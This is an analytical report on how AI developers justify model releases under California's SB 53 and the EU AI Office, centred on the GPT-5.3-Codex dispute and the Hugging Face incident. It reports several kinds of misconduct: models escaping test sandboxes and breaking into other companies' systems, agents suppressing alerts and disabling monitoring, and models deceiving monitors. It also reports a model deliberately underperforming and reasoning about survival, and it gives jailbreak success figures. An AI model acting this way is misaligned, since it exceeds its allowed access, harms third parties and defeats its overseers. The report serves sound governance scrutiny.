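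OpenAI responded that most of these findings came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. It also had no evidence that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text. A reader can assess this reply, and might object that a model that can evade monitoring on instruction could also do so if a hostile user asked. The overview does not give a level of evasion at which OpenAI would not have released the model.

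The independent analysis *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examined documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including the Muse Spark report. It assessed whether a reader could follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. It distinguishes documents that allow this from those that may still be candid and detailed but only summarise the company's judgement. Anthropic's cyber chapter fits the second description well.

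### What the August Risk Report adds

Anthropic's company-wide Risk Reports contain reasoning that would not fit easily in a single model's card. The August report is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026 (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic raised its ratings for two of four kinds of risk, though neither rating went above "low".

One of the two was the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which rose from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. It had chosen the higher one because of uncertainty, without new evidence. The company added a safety margin by deliberately assuming a higher risk than it had estimated. Readers can see that it did so, but the change of label gives little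 idea of the margin's size.

The other change followed the discovery that some of Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse had not been working as intended for eleven months. During that time, Anthropic could have described the filters in a system card in good faith and still given readers a false picture. To prevent this, someone has to check after the release that the published safeguards are working.

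*Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, says the report contained a lot of new information that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. The report comes out on its own schedule, though, so anyone retracing a particular release has to combine it with a system card written months earlier or later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, makes this easier by linking to the August report and the Frontier Compliance Framework.

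That card also describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of protection. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. As with Astra, the case for general release depends on how reliably those safeguards work.

### Outside testers

Anthropic gave a fairly full account of the outside testing of Opus 4.6. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's cyber capabilities for a week. It gave the model hundreds of hacking challenges and had it help human specialists with real tasks. The tests uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source and proprietary software.

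This is arguably stronger evidence of dangerous capability than any score in the card, because it involved real software. But Anthropic doesn't report how serious the vulnerabilities were or whether CAISI thought the model safe to release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model before release. Together, the two bodies examined cyber and weapons capabilities, misalignment and the ASL-3 safeguards.

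According to Anthropic, its specialist teams wrote a capabilities report, and another internal team reviewed and criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the RSP, then decided which safety level to apply. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results. The card doesn't include the internal team's criticisms, which would be some of the most useful material for an outsider.

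Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to fix and analyse the tests they were running on it. In principle, a misaligned model could have used this to hide its abilities. Anthropic considered the risk insignificant because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model. That reasoning is partly circular, since the finding may rest in part on results from the same testing systems.

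OpenAI's Astra overview mentions external jailbreak testing but doesn't name the testers or give their findings. For Muse Spark, Meta used third-party assessments by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, according to a daily.dev summary of the model's launch post.

### What the developers kept back

Anthropic's Risk Report from early 2026 lists an "[Appendix redacted]" in its table of contents, between an appendix on Anthropic's protection levels and another on the security of its models. Readers can see from the label that an appendix is missing, but not what it was about or why Anthropic removed it. To meet SB 53's standard for redactions, the report would have to describe the missing material elsewhere and give the reason for removing it.

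SB 53's redaction rule may not apply to Anthropic's Risk Reports, because it covers documents that the law requires a developer to publish, and Anthropic wrote these reports under its RSP. According to Webull, the updated RSP now requires Anthropic to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, so the company has voluntarily adopted part of the rule.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to check whether the draft of the August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew, and gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes. Claude began by disclosing a conflict of interest, since it was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. An outside reviewer with the same access would have been more convincing, but few outsiders get to read a company's internal messages.

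Developers withhold most of what the public can't see by leaving it out of what they publish, rather than by redacting it. Anthropic's chief executive received a capabilities report on Opus 4.6 before deciding on the safety level. Anthropic promised the two government institutes a "minimally redacted" copy of that report, but gave the public the system card instead. SB 53 requires only summaries, so Anthropic did not have to publish the report or explain what it left out of the card.

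The Opus 4.6 card gives two brief reasons for withholding information. Anthropic calls the model's training data a "proprietary mix", which amounts to a claim of commercial confidentiality. It also doesn't describe the vulnerabilities found with CAISI, which was going to report them to the software's maintainers. This is a good security reason for withholding the details, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. Neither reason explains why the card has no rule for deciding when a model's cyber capability is too dangerous to release.

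## What happened when a developer's reasons were challenged in California?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on 5 February 2026. Within five days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53. The group claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own safety framework required, not that it had failed to publish a report. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law.

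### Why OpenAI rated the model "High"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and the more severe Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defined a High cyber capability as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. A model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

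OpenAI ran three tests on the model. It linked each test to a skill that, according to its own analysis, attackers had needed in every past incident that caused severe harm in one of these two ways.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag exercises | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | About the same as its successor | About the same as its predecessor |
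| CVE-Bench | Doing so consistently, in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Carrying out a whole attack on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI wrote that the model's predecessor had fallen short on consistency, which CVE-Bench measures, so a gain of three percentage points on that benchmark may have decided the rating.

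OpenAI considered these passes necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice the intruder, and a scenario counted as passed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts. OpenAI therefore said only that it could not rule out that the model was High, and that it would treat it as High as a precaution. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left out this qualification when he called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

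### The safeguard in dispute

A High cyber rating is supposed to trigger four kinds of protection, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*. OpenAI must tighten its security, prevent outsiders from misusing the model, help other organisations defend themselves, and guard against the model acting deceptively or unpredictably when staff use it heavily inside the company. The dispute was about the last of these, the misalignment safeguards.

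In the introduction to the system card, OpenAI wrote that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". Much later in the card, it disclosed an exception: it monitored its staff's use of the model asynchronously, so the monitoring could reveal bad behaviour but not stop it. OpenAI admitted that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the case, written by Gallagher, places the disclosure on page 29.

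OpenAI then explained why it did not need anything better. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model with a High cyber rating needed misalignment safeguards. It had meant to require them only for models with High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI promised to make this explicit in future versions. It also wrote that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

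This defence works only if OpenAI was right about both the rule and the model.

### Was that the rule?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote after reading the documents that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode co-sponsored SB 53 and has an interest in seeing it enforced, but Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed with him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

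To sabotage its developer's research or copy itself to outside computers, a model would need both hacking skills and the ability to pursue a plan for a long time without help. A company could therefore reasonably choose the narrower rule and add expensive safeguards only once a model had both abilities. But this is an argument for adopting the rule, and the critics were asking whether OpenAI had already adopted it. OpenAI admitted that its wording could suggest the opposite, which makes the critics' reading seem at least natural.

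Whether the note was a change or a clarification matters under SB 53, because a developer must publicly justify a material change to its framework within 30 days but does not have to justify a clarification. If OpenAI had treated the note as a change, it could have released the model legally and then publicly explained why it was narrowing a safeguard just as its first model with a High cyber rating came out. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies change their plans as needed and forbids only violating them or lying about them.

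### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on proxy tests. The only proxy test it named there was TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and it gave no score. After the Midas Project's accusation, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result of the proxy tests.

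The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

The system card contains evidence on both sides, in chapters about other subjects. The most reassuring result came from Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex on multi-stage attack scenarios, none of which the model completed. Irregular explained in its *Model Evaluation* that the model repeatedly lost track of the task between stages and failed to adapt when its early assumptions proved wrong. This is roughly what one would expect from a model without long-range autonomy.

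Other results point the other way. OpenAI concluded from the Cyber Range that the model showed "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw it still making meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than any model it had tested before, though only on short tasks and when told to do so. Apollo found low rates of covert deception, but also cases in which the model deliberately underperformed and reasoned about "optimizing for survival". It noted that the gains in sabotage skill might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

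OpenAI did not weigh this evidence in its section on misalignment. It also used different standards of proof for cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as the cost of the safeguards or confidence in the experts' judgement, but OpenAI does not give one in the card.

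### How the system card does on the seven elements

OpenAI made two arguments for the release, one about hackers misusing the model and one about the model itself causing harm. The table applies the seven-element test to each argument.

| Element | Misuse by hackers | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Stated | Absent: no level for long-range autonomy |
| Results | Stated | Absent: no scores for the proxy tests |
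| Elicitation | Absent: methods given, but not how far the scores may fall short | Absent |
| Decision rule | Absent: no standard for sufficient safeguards | Absent: no account of how the proxy tests led to the conclusion |
| Safeguards | Stated | Stated: OpenAI describes its monitoring and says that it needed no more |
| Decision-makers | Inferable: the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership | Absent |
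| Conditions for change | Absent | Stated: evidence of long-range autonomy, though OpenAI gives no level |

A reader cannot fully retrace either argument, but the first is much more informative. OpenAI reported that outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that defeat a safeguard on every test request. They found six that worked completely and 14 that worked in part. Others spent 2,151 hours looking for individual mistakes in the filter and found 132 cases where it failed to block something it should have. These testers used earlier versions of Codex, and OpenAI was still adjusting the filter during the tests.

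OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks were "not blocking", meaning they were no reason to delay the launch, and promised to fix them. It argued that new jailbreaks would be hard to find, that its monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could respond quickly to any that became public.

The reader can test the first of these claims against the same document. The hired testers needed about 230 hours of work for each complete jailbreak. Britain's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. When allowed up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI observed that more skilled teams found jailbreaks faster. Its safeguards may therefore work better against amateurs than against the well-organised attackers in its threat model. The reader cannot find out how many jailbreaks would have stopped the launch,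 or how easy one would have had to be.

### Did publication make the disputed step visible?

The note OpenAI published clearly showed how the company read its framework. Anyone who read as far as the note could compare it with the framework and disagree, and several people did so within days. The summaries that SB 53 requires may have prompted the note, but OpenAI published system cards before the law existed and might have included the note anyway.

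Critics could see OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy and that it had no proper test, but they could not see what the proxy tests showed or what the experts had said. The Safety Advisory Group's role in reaching that conclusion became public only because a journalist asked.

Another case from the same week shows that a developer's reasons are harder to challenge when it publishes less. On 12 February, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run a new evaluation when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later added that further evaluations "confirm that the model was safe to launch". That statement is formulaic and gives no reasoning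 for an outsider to dispute.

A precise framework also makes a developer's decision easier to challenge, because readers can compare a model's result with the stated limit. In August 2025, before SB 53 was in force, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9% and argued that the rule did not apply to models designed for coding.

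OpenAI, too, was accused of breaking the law partly because its framework was fairly specific and the company admitted that it might appear to have departed from it. Gallagher argues that Anthropic protected itself in advance by publishing its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. She describes this framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If she is right, a critic would find it very hard to show that Anthropic had violated the framework.

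### The Attorney General's response

The California Attorney General's office told Fortune it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but would not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed.

The Attorney General could have pursued OpenAI for failing to comply with its framework and for making a misleading statement about compliance. The obvious candidate for a misleading statement is the sentence about "activating the associated safeguards." If the framework really was ambiguous, SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI on that charge. The exception covers only statements, so it would not obviously help with a charge of failing to comply. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and it might well hesitate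 to reject a company's reading of a document the company wrote.

Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have settled this one after the release either.

The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. The models had worked independently for days, and Johnston told Nolan that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now". The incident does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, since it involved later and more capable models. But OpenAI had named long-range autonomy in February as the condition for stronger safeguards, so its critics could hold it to that condition.

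They also asked whether the models had reached the Critical level. In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin thought the models fitted the description of that level. Johnston agreed that they did on a plain reading, but noted that the framework refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating and promised a technical report instead.

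### Why SB 53 did not reach the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation, and one of the two models was unreleased. The test involved no release decision, so OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report about it.

The law's duty to report critical safety incidents did not apply either. Developers normally have 15 days to report such an incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, so a break-in at another company's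 servers did not trigger it. Even if the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have reported it to a state office, not the public.

The duty to follow a published framework might have applied even without a release. In its framework, OpenAI promises misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, the same promise that was in dispute in February. If running the models in a large evaluation counts as internal use, the state could argue that OpenAI broke its framework. OpenAI could reply that a company has to test a model to find out which safeguards the model needs.

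### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Press accounts name two legal grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Associated Press, the Los Angeles Times, Reuters and CBS News do not mention SB 53 in their accounts, so it is unclear whether the complaint relies on it.

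The public nuisance claim concerns what OpenAI did, so the state could win on it without examining any safety document. Bonta alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Reuters reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of interfering with Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services.

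The Unfair Competition Law claim is more relevant to the reasons developers give, because part of it concerns what OpenAI told the public. According to CBS News, Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave assurances that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The complaint contrasts such promises with models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", in a passage quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

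Those press accounts do not connect the complaint to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, in which OpenAI had admitted that its internal monitoring could not prevent harm. But OpenAI could cite that admission as proof that it had been open about the limits of its oversight, and the state could cite it as proof that the company knew about those limits months before the attack.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports the company had published, and said the company was cooperating with the Attorney General's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

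The state disputes that OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which cites the news site CyberScoop, the state dismisses the company's answers in its complaint as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

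If the case continues, the court can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, such as messages and minutes from before the tests. Besides the penalties available under SB 53, the state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. It also wants the company to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky.

The lawsuit could also make developers more cautious about what they publish. If a company promises "constant oversight," the state can check that promise against the facts. The company could respond by improving its oversight or by dropping the promise.

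### Would new laws require reasons?

On 21 August, a month after it disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The legislative session was almost over, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it was unclear whether there was time to pass the changes.

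The request would have closed part of the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but it would not have required OpenAI to explain why it released a model or why it considered a test safe enough to run. The monitoring records could still help someone check such an explanation later if the developer had to keep them and show them to an outsider.

Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers still find it surprising that a model can be dangerous before its release. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request could also protect OpenAI from competition, since smaller developers would find the monitoring harder to afford. Explaining a decision should cost much less than monitoring every training run, so his objection is weaker against a requirement to give reasons.

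New York and Illinois have passed laws with stronger requirements than SB 53, and OpenAI has backed both, according to The Next Web. Gallagher describes New York's RAISE Act as another law that makes companies publish safety frameworks and follow them. She says it lets companies write the rules themselves and check their own compliance, so it would not have resolved the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

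Audits, which the Illinois law SB 315 provides for, could do more. Reuters reports that some members of Congress have also proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could have read the proxy test results, asked the Safety Advisory Group how it reached its view, and decided whether "in conjunction with" was a fair reading of the framework. Whether an auditor would do this depends on what the audit must cover. A security audit might cover only how well a company protects its systems. A compliance audit would have to address what the framework means, but an annual one could come months after the release.

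Gallagher doubts that audits would be enough, because an auditor who checks a company against a weak framework will probably find that it complied. She prefers the model of US financial accounting, in which a specialist non-profit writes the standards under a regulator's supervision. She also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who disagrees. Like the law's supporters in 2025, he considers SB 53's lack of prescribed standards arguably a strength. The GPT-5.3-Codex case gives some support to both views. OpenAI did not yet know how to measure long-range autonomy, so a legislature could hardly have set a limit for it. But an outside standard could have specified what a company must do when it cannot measure an ability that its own rule depends on.

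California may move in that direction. On 18 November, two days after the lawsuit, the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026). Common standards would let outsiders judge a release by something other than the developer's own framework, and continuing oversight could let a public body question the developer's reasons. Neither would necessarily require the developer to publish those reasons.

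## What is known about the reports filed with the EU AI Office?

Very little is known about the reports filed with the EU AI Office. A search found no published Model Report and no published summary of one under Measure 10.2 of the Code. A signatory may have posted a report or summary on its own site, or mentioned its filings in a framework or system card. The lack of a public copy is not evidence of the reports' quality, good or bad.

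OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the Safety and Security chapter and released advanced models since August 2025. In principle, the AI Office should therefore hold a Model Report for each systemic-risk model they put on the EU market in that time. There may be fewer reports than models, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets a developer cover several models in one report if their assessments make sense only together. Anthropic could plausibly have done this for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

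A signatory could also argue that its system card already counts as the summary. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, for example, contains far more than the high-level descriptions that Measure 10.2 requires.

### Why the public cannot see them

Under the Code, the AI Office handles signatories' submissions according to Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. This does not stop a developer from publishing its own report. Measure 7.7 mentions a publicly accessible link as one way to file, so a company could put the whole report online and send the Office the link. The Code does not require companies to publish the full report, and it requires them to publish a summary only under certain conditions.

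An outsider could request a Model Report under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right to ask for documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. Several of the regulation's exceptions would probably apply. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, and disclosing how testers bypassed a model's biological safeguards might do so. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document falls under an exception, the Commission must release the rest.

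It is unclear whether anyone has requested a Model Report under the regulation, and no outcome is known. A request for the reasons alone would probably have a better chance than one for the full report with its test samples. An even narrower request could be limited to a list of the models covered and the dates the reports arrived. Such a list seems unlikely to reveal any trade secret, and it would show whether developers filed on time.

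### What a well-filled report could contain

No real report is available. The nearest public substitute is METR's example, a hypothetical template for a safety framework rather than a Model Report. METR does not believe that the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A Model Report has to show how a developer assessed a particular model, so most promises in a framework imply something that the report should contain. The right-hand column below lists these implied contents, inferred from the Code's reporting rules.

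| Promise in METR's hypothetical framework | What a well-filled Model Report could then contain |
|---|---|
| Short tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of later training, and before the model gets new tools | The results of these tests, and any that led to a closer look |
| A cyber tier for models that solve, half the time, challenges that take a median expert eight hours | The success rate on challenges of that length, and the test conditions |
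| Safety margins that depend on the level of uncertainty | The size of each margin and the reason for it |
| Strong protection against theft before developing a model that reaches the cyber tier | The protections in place, and any outside review of them |
| Release only if the risk is acceptable | The argument that it is, and what would undermine that argument |
| A full reassessment of the most capable models at least every six months | A changelog of what changed and why |

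Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing power. If a model's effective compute grew tenfold during training, it would double just over three times, so its developer would have at least three sets of early results to report.

METR's draft lists when the short tests take place but leaves the reasons to the developer, with a bracketed note to add a justification. A company could copy the template, fill that gap with a stock phrase, and have a framework that looked complete but did not explain the timing. The draft also has a key showing which passages derive from the Code, which from SB 53, and which from neither. Real system cards would be easier to check if they included a similar key.

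### What the AI Office can now demand

In the Code's first year, the AI Office relied largely on providers' cooperation. The Commission had promised to treat early signatories as acting in good faith, and the Future of Life Institute described the year as time for providers to work with the Office to meet the standards. Before the year ended, Pisonero Hernández quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, as saying that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" in August 2026.

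*The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, on the legal site Mondaq, describes the escalating powers the Office has had since then. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request documents and other information from any provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it signed the Code. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

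Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can impose these fines for an incomplete or misleading answer to an information request as well as for breaking the Act's main rules, so the Office has a reason to ask formally about things that a Model Report should already cover.

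An implementing regulation came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It sets out how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings. It also provides for access to the file, which in EU proceedings normally means access for the accused company, not the public.

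### The first information requests

The AI Office began requesting information under Article 91 within weeks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq dates them to 29 August, and Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

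Virkkunen later said that the Office had sent two sets of questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. The questions on safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some from China. The questions on copyright and training data went to about twenty. Mondaq reports that more than thirty companies received the copyright questions alone, but Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* gives that figure as the Commission's total for both subjects, which fits Virkkunen's numbers better.

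The safety questions covered how companies secure their models, use external evaluators, and monitor models already on the market. The Office also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations. By 9 November all the companies had replied and the Office was analysing their answers, Virkkunen told four Portuguese news outlets, including Diário de Notícias (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*).

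A signatory's Model Report should already describe its security and its external evaluators. A common questionnaire may still have been the simplest way to compare companies, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code and owe no Model Report. The Office may also have wanted more recent answers, with a possible fine for misleading ones. The questionnaire therefore does not establish that the reports were poor or that the Office had not received them.

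Since October, press accounts have called the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic an investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents and that the AI Office judged these insufficient. That is the closest thing to a public verdict on anything the companies have filed. But the documents seem to have concerned that summer's test incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, so the verdict may not apply to the companies' Model Reports.

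Virkkunen called the requests a first step and said formal investigations could follow. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction by October, and it seems to have done neither since. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it.

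### Should the summer's incidents have led to updates?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. An incident report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what caused it, but in an updated Model Report the developer has to establish whether its reasons for accepting the model's risks still hold.

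Measure 7.6 lists both near misses and serious incidents as possible grounds for updating a Model Report, so a developer cannot avoid an update just by arguing that the damage was small.

There is a strong case for OpenAI to update its Model Report for one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. That model had apparently been released, and Model Reports must address loss of control. If OpenAI's justification relied on the model staying within the limits its operators set, or on its being unable to carry out a long attack alone, the attack contradicted that justification. The other model was unreleased, so any account of it would belong in its first Model Report.

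Anthropic has a better argument against updating its report. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three in which its models had got into other organisations' systems through weak passwords or unprotected access points. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic could say that the fault lay in the setup, and that the incidents revealed no ability it had not already reported. But the Code also treats a model's behaviour as part of the risk, and breaking into real companies' systems during a misconfigured test is evidence about that behaviour.

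Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, go further by requiring risk assessment throughout a model's lifecycle, which they define as starting when its main training run begins.

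This dispute matters less for updates than for fines over the incidents themselves, because Measure 7.6 concerns the justification for a model already on the market. An incident in a test can undermine that justification even if the law doesn't cover the test, just as a failed crash test can cast doubt on cars already on the road.

No update following the incidents is publicly known. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for one, and by late November about four months had passed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 6 November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety practices. A thorough update would have answered much of the last question. The Commission also asked about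 reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), which Model Reports should already cover under Measure 7.5. These questions suggest that the Office may have received no updates, or received some and found them too thin.

### Candour and outside checking

Because the reports are confidential, a developer can tell the AI Office things it would never publish, such as the exact method that defeated a filter or doubts that an opponent might use in court. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies partly on the company's public assurances, gives developers a new reason to worry that their statements will be used against them.

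Companies may still not be fully candid with a regulator that can restrict their models. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said in October that developers' warnings about their own systems might be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She was talking about public statements, but a lawyer reviewing a draft Model Report might soften it in response.

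Private reporting has not kept the Commission fully informed so far. Virkkunen said that the Office had received incident reports but lacked a complete picture, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She did not blame concealment alone, since the companies themselves sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. Keeping reports confidential does not help the Office learn about incidents that the companies haven't noticed.

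The main drawback of keeping the reports secret is that few people can check them for mistakes. Pisonero Hernández reported before August that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The EU has since announced 38 more staff for the Office, but it is unclear how many will assess models. When OpenAI published its doubtful reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, outsiders challenged it within days. If the passage had appeared only in a Model Report, the challenge would have had to come from the AI Office's staff.

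The Commission has let more people contribute to its oversight without publishing anything. According to the Commission, its Scientific Panel consists mostly of academics, who have signed confidentiality declarations. The panel contributed questions to the November requests, but it is unclear whether its members can read Model Reports. Employees can also use a new whistleblower tool to report violations confidentially, which could help if a report left out something they knew.

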